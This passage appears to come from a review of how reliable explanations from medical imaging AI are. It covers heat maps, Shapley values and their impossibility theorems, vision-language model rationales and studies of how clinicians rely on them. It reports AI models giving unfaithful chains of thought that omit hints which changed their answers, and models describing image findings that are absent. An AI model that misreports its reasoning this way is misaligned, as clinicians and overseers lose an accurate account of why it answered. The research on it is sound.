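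Reviews of the field are still cautious about heat maps. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* says heat maps and similar tools can be unstable and sensitive to how the software prepares the image, and concludes that developers should not treat them as proof that a model is safe. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* says the faithfulness and stability of heat maps are limited "without dedicated validation" and recommends inherently interpretable designs where feasible.

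There are signs of better localisation and of designs that pass the scrambling test, but neither transformer paper repeats Arun's four tests on a medical foundation model. The older test passes don't apply to transformers either. Grad-CAM takes its channels from the last convolutional layer, and a pure transformer has no such layer, so a developer has to choose other internal values and arrange them in a grid. The result may still be called Grad-CAM, but it is a different calculation on a different kind of network, so Adebayo's 2018 result for photographs is not evidence that it works.

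## Are the failures a flaw of today's methods or a limit in principle?

A manufacturer whose heat map fails the scrambling test can look for a better method, which may fix failures caused by rough approximations or poor design. Other failures would remain even if the software did every calculation perfectly, because the question of what the model used can have more than one correct answer.

### Two correct answers for one X-ray

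A very simple detector could output 1 if an X-ray shows a lung edge or a chest drain, and 0 if it shows neither. If a patient's X-ray shows both, the output is 1. How much did each feature contribute?

SHAP answers with Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a game among its players. The features join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the output when it joins. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

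$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before feature $i$.

With an empty baseline (an X-ray that shows neither the lung edge nor the drain), the output starts at 0. Whichever feature is added first raises the output to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5.

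Another common method removes one feature at a time from the complete X-ray. Removing either the drain or the lung edge leaves the output at 1, because the other feature is enough to produce it. The method therefore gives each feature a contribution of 0.

Both calculations are correct. Shapley values divide the output among the features, while removal tests whether the output depends on one feature when the other is present. A doctor could take the two zeros to mean that neither feature mattered, although removing both would make the flag disappear. A doctor could also take the drain's value of 0.5 to mean that the score would halve without it, although the score would stay the same as long as the other feature was present.

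It would be right for a different detector with the same Shapley values. The table shows three detectors that output 1 for this patient and in which each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5.

| How the detector works | Shapley values (edge, drain) | Output for a lung edge without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Each feature adds half | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It needs both features | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

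The third detector would miss every collapsed lung that has no drain yet, but on this X-ray its SHAP values are identical to those of a detector that would catch them all.

The values also depend on the baseline. SHAP software usually fills in absent features from a set of reference cases and averages the results. Suppose half of the reference X-rays show a drain and none shows a lung edge. The first detector then outputs 0.5 on average before any of the patient's features are added, and each feature gets only 0.25. If all the reference X-rays show a drain, each feature gets 0. Choosing the reference cases is part of defining the question, because it determines whom the software compares the patient with.

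### The impossibility theorem

The three detectors illustrate a much more general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that under fairly mild conditions, feature attributions need not be any better than guesswork for working out how a model would respond if a feature changed. The conditions are:

- The method is complete, which means that its values add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output on the baseline.
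- The method is linear. If the model simply adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get on its own.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in one way near this case and bend freely elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.
- The baseline includes values some distance from the case in question, as a black image does.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. (The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel, so it does not strictly cover the yes-or-no features of the detectors above.)

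Suppose that a user sees the value for one feature and has to decide whether the model responds to changes in that feature or ignores them. Her sensitivity is her chance of recognising a model that responds, and her specificity is her chance of recognising one that doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues measure both on the models in the family that are hardest for her. They prove that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

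She could reach a total of 1 by tossing a coin without looking at the explanation.

The proof constructs pairs of models in which one responds to the feature on images close to this patient's X-ray and the other ignores it. SHAP and integrated gradients also depend on what a model does on the baseline, which may be far from the X-ray. So it is possible to change how each model behaves away from the X-ray until the feature gets the same value in both, without changing how either behaves near it. Someone who sees only the attribution then cannot tell the two models apart.

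A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the feature makes no difference, though both inferences are common. Bilodeau and colleagues cite, for example, researchers who concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares patients' survival between treatments.

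This is a worst-case result, and developers do not normally train networks to have misleading Shapley values. But the problem also arises in models that weren't designed to produce it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a family of very simple curves with one randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution can be wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight public datasets and tested whether attributions revealed which features mattered and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

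The image experiments are limited evidence about medical heat maps. They used small pictures of things like handwritten digits and tested single pixels, whereas a radiologist wants to know about a whole region, such as the drain. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments did not test any groups.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, LIME or Grad-CAM, which sets negative cells to zero so that its map no longer adds up to the score. It also doesn't apply to linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows correctly whether the output responds to a change in a feature if the change is small enough, but removing a chest drain is probably too large a change.

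### What the user has to know already

A user can learn more from an explanation if she already knows something about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) analyzes models for tabular data and works out how much she needs to know.

Before she sees an explanation, she knows the model's prediction for this patient and the family of models it belongs to, such as decision trees. Many models in that family would make the same prediction. The explanation rules out any that would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if ruling out these models leaves fewer possible patterns of predictions on some random sample of other patients. If every pattern is still possible, she has learned nothing from the explanation about how the model treats other patients.

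By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A deep enough tree can put each patient in a separate tiny region, so it can produce any predictions for other patients without changing the SHAP values for the patient in question. SHAP values become informative if the user knows that the tree has at most, say, five levels of questions. Gradients are likewise uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a smooth function, but become informative if she also knows limits on how steep it is and how quickly its slope can change.

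What a counterfactual tells the user depends on whether the software guarantees that it is the *nearest* case with a different prediction, which users rarely see. With that guarantee, the user knows that every case closer to the patient gets the same prediction as the patient. In practice, programs search for a nearby case and cannot guarantee that it is the nearest, so the user learns the prediction for one other case and nothing about its neighbours. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, but one without that guarantee does not show that slightly different data would have had the same effect.

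Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation of these kinds is uninformative for such a flexible family, any finite number of them is too. If explanations highlight the drain for weeks, a hospital still has good reason to investigate, but the explanations alone cannot prove what the model will do with the next patient.

The definition is strict because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. Trained networks probably behave more regularly than the strangest networks in their family, and an explanation could make some behaviour likely without proving it. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work. The definition is also lenient, since an explanation only has to rule out a single pattern of predictions, and it can easily do that and still be useless to a doctor.

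### Different methods and repeated runs

Explanation methods can disagree about the same model. If they agreed, a manufacturer might reasonably ignore some of this theory. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on four public datasets, none of them medical. One network used seven features to predict whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm, had rated a defendant as high-risk for reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features ran in opposite directions for some defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

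The results for photographs depended on the size of the features. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the same ready-made image regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. This is mildly encouraging for radiology, where regions matter more than pixels. However, LIME and SHAP both work by altering the input and measuring how the output changes, so they could share the same errors.

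As the X-ray with two features shows, explanation methods can give different answers without any of them being wrong, but developers have no settled way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had run into such disagreements in their work. In a separate study, the researchers showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

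*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different explanation methods agree about it. This could help if the training makes the model simpler, because the methods tend to give similar explanations of simple models. But two methods can also agree on the wrong feature.

Even a single method can give different explanations for the same patient. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and cases, drawing 100 new reference cases for each run. On a diabetes dataset of 392 people, the most important feature kept its place in about 96% of the runs. On a credit dataset of 45,000 people, it did so in only 70%, and two runs had different top features 43% of the time. Explanations could be unstable even for predictions with very high confidence. If software for estimating heart risk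 behaved like the credit model, a doctor who reopened a patient's file could find a different main reason for the same score.

### Choosing which explanation to show

This variety gives the manufacturer a choice of explanations. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) list four ways a provider can influence an explanation: by choosing the method, its settings, the model or the reference data. Each choice can be technically defensible. On a diabetes dataset, they trained two kinds of model that agreed on 94% of their predictions. SHAP could still explain the same prediction quite differently for the two models, so a provider could pick the model with the more convenient explanations and lose little accuracy.

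A provider can hide a model's flaw without being dishonest. Suppose an engineer tries five explanation methods on a pneumothorax detector. Three maps highlight the chest drain and two highlight the lung edge. She assumes the first three methods work badly on X-rays, and the company ships one of the other two because radiologists find it convincing. The company has then discarded the maps that might have shown that the detector was relying on the drain.

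A dishonest provider could even build a model that discriminates in its real decisions while its explanations look harmless, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019).

Bordt and colleagues distinguish adversarial situations, such as a dispute between a bank and a rejected customer, from cooperative ones, in which everyone wants the best explanation. They count medical diagnosis as largely cooperative because a company that builds diagnostic software wants to help the doctors who use it. That seems fair for everyday use, but when a notified body assesses the device, the company and the assessor have opposing interests, like the bank and the customer. The company wants a certificate, and the assessor is supposed to look for reasons to refuse one. If a patient sues over a missed pneumothorax, the company will also prefer the map that makes its device look sensible.

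Outsiders would find it hard to catch a misleading explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied auditors who can collect a model's decisions and explanations but cannot look inside it. They found that even basic consistency checks may need an extremely large number of queries, particularly when the data have many dimensions. An X-ray shrunk for a typical network still has about 50,000 dimensions, one per pixel. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who is allowed to query the model can test its decisions directly and so does not need the provider's explanations.

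### What better engineering can fix

Differences between repeated runs are mostly a technical problem. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values without random sampling, as *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* describes. For other models, a manufacturer can reduce the differences by using more reference cases or averaging several runs. In one experiment by Hwang and colleagues, SHAP took about 24 hours for 9,000 cases, or roughly ten seconds each, so averaging five runs for one patient would take less than a minute.

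Explanations can also become more stable but less accurate. Hwang and colleagues tried a popular shortcut that replaces the reference cases with a few typical ones. The runs became much more consistent, but on the credit data, the top three features differed substantially from those calculated with all the reference cases in 78% to 90% of comparisons. If a manufacturer reported only how well the runs agreed, this shortcut would look like an improvement.

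Restricting the model solves more of the problem than improving the explanation. In an additive model, which adds up a separate function of each feature, Shapley values recover each feature's contribution exactly. Knowing one patient's contributions still reveals little about other patients if those functions can jump around freely, so Günther and colleagues would also want a limit on their complexity. The nearest equivalent for images is training a network to resist small misleading changes, which usually costs accuracy, as Boreiko and colleagues found. (Whether regulators should insist on simpler models is a separate question.)

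*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that post-hoc explanations are bound to be unstable because they approximate a complex function with a simpler one, and that AI systems should instead reason within a structure that experts specify in advance. This position paper reports no experiments, and its claim is too broad. Exact Shapley values for a shallow tree involve no such approximation, and a gradient that can change only slowly will be similar for similar patients. The argument is more convincing for large, unrestricted networks, which most imaging devices use.

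### Where the claim has to be narrower

Better calculations cannot produce a single map that supports every claim a manufacturer might make. For example, a network might use the brightness of an empty corner of the X-ray to correct for exposure. The corner contains no information about the lung, but the network needs it to read the lung correctly. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals for giving importance to suppressors. This is a failing if the manufacturer claims that the map shows signs of disease, but a map that is claimed to show what the model used should highlight the corner.

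Sometimes a less detailed explanation is more reliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, attributions to single features fail even for some very simple functions, and that attributions to groups can succeed. Drains and collapsed lungs are strongly correlated in hospital images. For the X-ray with two features, a method could treat the lung edge and the drain as one group and give it the full value of 1, which is correct for all three detectors in the table. The manufacturer could then truthfully say that the detector used something in that group, but not whether it used the drain.

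If the question is specific enough, the manufacturer can skip the attribution and test the model. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple test that changes a feature at random many times and checks whether the output ever moves by more than a chosen amount. The test never raises a false alarm about a feature that the model ignores. For a single feature, its chance of detecting one that matters is

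$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of times the model runs, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in the output that counts, $\delta$ is how far the feature may vary, and $L$ is a known limit on how fast the output can change. To detect a 1% change in the output when the feature varies by 5%, with $L = 1$, five runs give a 92% chance. The number grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels that contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs.

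A chest drain covers far more than ten pixels, so testing every possible change to it is not feasible. But the manufacturer only needs to know what happens when the drain is absent. It can paint the drain out of several hundred test X-rays and report how much the scores fall. The result would show how much the detector relies on drains in general, but would not fully explain any single flag.

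## Are written explanations from language models more reliable?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can give a doctor reasons in words. If asked whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, it might write, "A thin pleural line is visible at the top of the left lung, with no lung markings beyond it. This indicates a pneumothorax." The doctor can understand this at once and look for the line, but finding out whether the line influenced the model's answer is much harder.

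### How a model writes its reasons

A vision encoder, an image network, first turns the X-ray into numerical features. *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation* describes how developers align these features with a language model. The language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it calculates the probability of each possible continuation from the image features, the question and the text so far, then picks one. It produces both full radiology reports and two-sentence rationales this way.

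The rationale is therefore another output of the model, and nothing in the process records which features made "pneumothorax" probable. The model learned from reports in which radiologists who diagnosed a pneumothorax often mentioned a pleural line. If a chest drain makes the model likely to diagnose a pneumothorax, it can also make the model likely to mention a pleural line, whether or not the X-ray shows one. *A Rationale-Conditioned Image-Contrast Audit of OCT Dependence in Vision-Language Models*, which concerns eye scans, accordingly treats the rationale as an observed variable, not as a verified account of the computation.

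A rationale that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. But many models write their reasoning first, as a "chain of thought", and then use it as part of the input for calculating the answer. This makes it possible for the text to be faithful but does not guarantee it, because the model can still draw on the image and the question in ways that the text leaves out.

### The hint test

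The standard test of faithfulness adds a cue that changes the model's answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted cues, such as an answer suggested by an authority figure, that shifted the models' answers but were not mentioned in the explanations.

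*CRoS* (2026) uses a strict version of the test. The researchers select questions that the model answers correctly, then ask them again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. They count only the cases in which the model switches to that answer:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the rationale admits the hint's influence}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied a hint test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. The unfaithful rationales were longer than the faithful ones, so a doctor cannot assume that a detailed explanation is faithful.

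Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download), some from early 2026. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The average was 53.9% for hints that invited the model to defer to someone else's suggestion. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A device that displays only the final answer could therefore hide an acknowledgement made in the chain of thought.

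These results show that low rates are not inevitable, but they don't establish a rate for the leading commercial models of late 2026. The scoring is also uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt. This seems right in some cases. A hint might lead a model to reconsider a faint line on an X-ray that it would otherwise have dismissed, and the line would then be a real reason for the answer, though not the only one. But the omission can still mislead a doctor. If she writes "suspected pneumothorax" on the request form and the model agrees, citing a pleural line, she will probably take this as independent confirmation, even though her own note may have changed the model's answer.

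Moll and colleagues gave cues, including a fake radiologist's opinion and a box drawn on the image, to a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) reports that, in Moll and colleagues' study, written cues shifted the explanations more than image cues did, and accurate answers did not reliably come with good explanations.

### Does the answer follow the reasoning?

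Bhowal and Mahanta tested whether a medical model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. They changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and had the model continue from the edited text to an answer. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change to match the edit.

The answer followed the edited reasoning in 73.5% of the eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma, two small medical models, so the reasoning clearly affects their answers. But when the edit changed the side of the body, LLaVA-Med's answers followed it in only 17.2% of cases and MedGemma's in 47.4%, although each of these two figures is based on fewer than 40 cases. A model that often gives the same answer after its reasoning is changed from the left lung to the right is a poor guide to where to put a chest drain.

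A model's answer can also follow its written reasoning when neither depends on the patient's image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* that a version of LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question about a chest X-ray, whichever X-ray they showed it. The two experiments used different questions, but together they show why testing the text alone is not enough.

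*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports that models are often less accurate on medical images when they reason step by step before answering than when they answer directly. A manufacturer might therefore have to choose between more accurate answers with rationales added afterwards and less accurate answers that the rationales helped to produce.

### Does the reasoning follow the image?

Reading a model's written explanation cannot establish that the model looked at the image. The simplest test is to withhold the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The team also trained a small language model on questions about chest X-rays without giving it any X-rays. It outscored both the leading models and radiologists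 on a held-out test by exploiting patterns in the questions, and some of its rationales were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, told three newer models that an image was attached when it was not, and varied the description of the patient. GPT-5.4 diagnosed a pneumothorax in 54% of its responses when the patient was a 32-year-old white man asking about his chest X-ray. For a Black man of the same age, it diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77%. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always declined to give a diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.7 usually declined too, but diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses about a 65-year-old white man's "skin mole". In 62 of those, the prose included a note that the image was missing, but the separate diagnosis field still contained a disease. Hospital software that read only that field would pass on the diagnosis without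 the warning.

Later models do better on blank images. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Shown a plain grey picture, none of them reported a finding, and all asked for a better image. (The instructions allowed them to ask, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the models.)

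In a harder test, Gurram and colleagues replaced only the lesion with artificial healthy tissue and asked the same yes-or-no question. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. The models still reported the finding in 41.1% to 61.6% of the images with the lesion removed. They denied it 27 to 47 percentage points more often after the lesion was removed than after the control edit. The gap would be close to 100 points for a model that relied entirely on the visible lesion.

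Some of these answers may have been correct, because the editing was imperfect. Specialists who did not know which images had been edited still saw the finding on 16 of the 36 erased images. The models reported the finding 43.3% of the time on the other 20, which the specialists accepted as free of it. The experiment did not test rationales, but any plausible rationale for one of those answers would have to describe a lesion that was no longer there.

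Sharma, Long and colleagues (*CheXthought*, 2026) came closer to testing rationales by asking models for step-by-step reasoning about chest X-rays. They blacked out the region that mattered for the diagnosis. MedGemma 1.5 still reported a pneumothorax in 75% of the pneumothorax cases, and Qwen3-VL did so in 41.6%. A blacked-out region could itself resemble a pneumothorax, because trapped air also looks dark on an X-ray. But MedGemma also kept 71.4% of its findings of pneumonia, which normally looks white. In a separate comparison, radiologists who did not know the source of the rationales rated MedGemma's 4.13 out of 5 on average. They were judging the quality of the text, so a model could score well even if it depended only weakly on the image.

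Training can make a model's written findings depend more on the image. Two models that Sharma and colleagues trained on radiologists' spoken reasoning never reported a pneumothorax after the region showing it was blacked out, although both still invented findings when given no image. A small model that Gurram and colleagues trained on edited images reported only 9.6% of erased lesions. But it also missed the pneumothorax in all 100 affected patients in a new test set, because its training had included hardly any cases of it.

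### A wrong finding and a false reason

A written explanation can fail because the finding it names is not in the image, or because the model did not base its answer on that finding. Either failure can occur without the other, as the sentence about the pleural line shows.

| Is the line on the X-ray? | What led to the answer | The rationale is |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The line | Correct and faithful |
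| Yes | The chest drain | Correct but unfaithful |
| No | A skin fold that the model mistook for a line | Wrong but faithful |
| No | The chest drain | Wrong and unfaithful |

A radiologist can check the X-ray to see whether the line is there, but if it is, she cannot tell whether the model used the line or the drain.

Many tests of written medical explanations check for wrong statements. *ClinHallu* (2026) separates errors in recognising what the image shows, recalling medical knowledge and combining the two. *Med-StepBench* (2026) checks the intermediate steps on CT and PET scans, where a plausible diagnosis can hide an earlier mistake. A model could still pass such tests with correct statements that had no influence on its answer.

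To find a false reason, someone has to change the image and see how the model responds. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes doing this phrase by phrase. A program locates the region that a phrase refers to, disrupts it and asks the model the same question again. If "pleural line" reappears after the top of the lung has become unreadable, the phrase probably did not depend on that region. The paper acknowledges that the program may pick the wrong region. A developer could also add a drain to an X-ray of healthy lungs. If the model then diagnosed a pneumothorax and cited a pleural line, both the diagnosis and the reason would be false.

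### When a written finding can be checked

Text can describe a finding more precisely than a heat map can. Colour over the top of the lung could refer to a pleural line, a drain or a rib, and it cannot show that something is absent. If the text instead reports "a pleural line with no lung markings beyond it", a radiologist can check the image for that finding. If she confirms it, she has good evidence of a pneumothorax, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

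An unfaithful rationale can therefore still be useful as an argument, but only if it cites a specific, visible finding that would support the diagnosis, and the radiologist has the time and skill to check for it. Linking each phrase to a box or outline on the image makes checking quicker, and *Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging* describes such links as easier to audit than attention maps. The box or outline shows where to look, but it is not evidence that the model used the finding.

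Even a specialist can make mistakes when checking an image. In the study by Gurram and colleagues, the radiologist reported a finding on 5 of 29 unedited images that were supposed to be free of it. A confidently worded explanation might make such mistakes more likely, since a reader who expects a pleural line may mistake a skin fold for one. Only experiments with clinicians can show how often this happens and whether clinicians check written findings more carefully than heat maps.

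Some written explanations give doctors little to check. A model that predicts from an eye scan how well a patient will respond to treatment may cite fluid in the retina. The doctor can confirm that the fluid is there, but not that it justifies the prediction. Other explanations, such as "findings consistent with early disease", are too vague to refute. An explanation can also contain only true statements but leave out the sign that points to a different diagnosis.

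Fluent text is most dangerous when the model has missed something. A model that misses a pneumothorax may write, "Both lungs are fully expanded, and no pleural line is visible." This sounds like the result of a careful search, but it doesn't point the radiologist to any particular part of the X-ray. To check it, she has to read the whole image herself. If she relies on it instead, she may send the patient home with an untreated pneumothorax.

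## Do explanations help clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

A clinician can make a mistake by accepting a wrong AI output or by overriding a correct one. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. An explanation may make one mistake rarer and the other more common. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for an AI system that checks 1,000 X-rays for pneumothorax and gets 100 wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
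|---|---|---|
| AI errors that clinicians correct (out of 100) | 40 | 35 |
| Correct outputs that clinicians override (out of 900) | 45 | 18 |
| Final accuracy | 89.5% | 91.7% |

With explanations, the clinicians give 917 correct final answers instead of 895, but they catch five fewer of the AI's errors. The whole improvement comes from clinicians overriding the AI less often when it is correct. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the explanations improve diagnoses, but not that they help clinicians oversee the AI.

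In symbols, let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that clinicians correct and $w$ the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override. Then

$$\text{final accuracy} = (1-e)(1-w) + ec.$$

This calculation assumes a yes-or-no question, so anyone who overrides a wrong answer gives the right one. The explanations lower $w$, the share of the AI's correct answers that clinicians override, from 5% to 2%. They also lower $c$, the share of its wrong answers that clinicians override, from 40% to 35%. The two effects cancel out if the AI's error rate, $e$, is 37.5%, and above that rate the same clinicians would be less accurate with explanations than without. Researchers can therefore change whether a study finds that explanations help by choosing how many AI errors to include.

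These clinicians override the AI 53 times instead of 85, and 66% of their overrides are right, up from 47%, so they have not necessarily become worse judges of it. A hospital might accept this trade-off if the missed errors do little harm. But Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers can detect anomalies, and $c$ is the number most relevant to that requirement. To study such effects, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting changes from correct to incorrect as well as corrections.

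*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in a real experiment. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants correctly overrode it in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

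*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of deliberately biased models. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the cases came with AI predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also saw explanations and 231 did not.

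Clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with an ordinary model and explanations than with no AI. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that the drop was 9.1 points among clinicians who also saw explanations. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The explanations may have helped slightly, but most of the drop remained. This is evidence against the idea that a doctor who sees a heat map over a chest drain will realise what is wrong with the model.

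In another experiment, from 2022, 220 US physicians diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was correct, physicians were 92.8% accurate with boxes and 85.3% accurate with comparison images. When it was wrong, they were 23.6% accurate with boxes and 26.1% accurate with comparison images, and this difference was not significant.

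Over all the cases, the physicians with boxes were right 75.7% of the time and the others 70.7%. This resembles the invented example, since the gain of five points came with no sign that the physicians with boxes caught more of the AI's errors. Every physician saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show how either kind compares with none. Each physician also saw only two pieces of wrong advice, too few to detect a modest difference.

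Two of the eight patients had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). For these patients, 297 of 313 diagnoses were correct when the advice was pneumothorax, but only 26 of 115 were correct when the advice was pneumonia. Most of these physicians could evidently see a pneumothorax when the advice mentioned it, but they mostly missed it when the advice suggested something else.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) included a condition without explanations. Its participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays in four sets of 20: one with the AI's suggestion alone, one with a Grad-CAM heat map, one with a written explanation and one with both. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time.

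Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, accuracy with text explanations alone was 6.2 percentage points lower than with heat maps alone and 7.3 points lower than with both. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw only text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. When the AI was wrong, a poor explanation could help participants notice the error. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, and participants who saw its badly rated explanations did better than those who saw only the suggestion. But when a text explanation of a wrong suggestion was clinically sound, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the suggestion than they were without any explanation. With heat maps,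 accuracy fell by 4.9 points when a good map accompanied a wrong suggestion or a poor map accompanied a correct one.

So an explanation helped when it looked wrong in the cases where the AI was wrong. Kayser and colleagues point out that this property is different from faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system with the highlighted punctuation marks would have it too. Making an explanation look better can therefore do harm. The template Yuan and colleagues used to tidy up heat maps would also tidy up the maps of false flags, which could remove the radiologist's only warning.

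Showing both heat maps and text worked best when the quality of the explanations matched the AI's correctness, with accuracy 4.5 points higher than with heat maps alone and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. Perhaps participants compared the text with the heat map and became suspicious when the two conflicted.

### Experienced doctors, students and the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; later version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) compared people with very different amounts of medical training. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training tried to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how each kind of AI assistance changed the participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

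| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Methods that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations simply made people follow the AI more often. Written explanations still had the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right five times out of six.

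In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. The AI was correct in about 79% of cases. The physicians ranked the correct disease first in only 11.5% of cases before seeing the AI's answer, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI answers had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation came with them, and Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient.

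That conclusion seems too strong. When physicians are right only 11.5% of the time, wrong advice can't lower their accuracy much. If a physician would have named the wrong disease anyway and instead copies the AI's wrong answer, her accuracy doesn't change, even though she followed wrong advice. To show that physicians resist wrong advice, an experiment needs cases that they would usually get right on their own.

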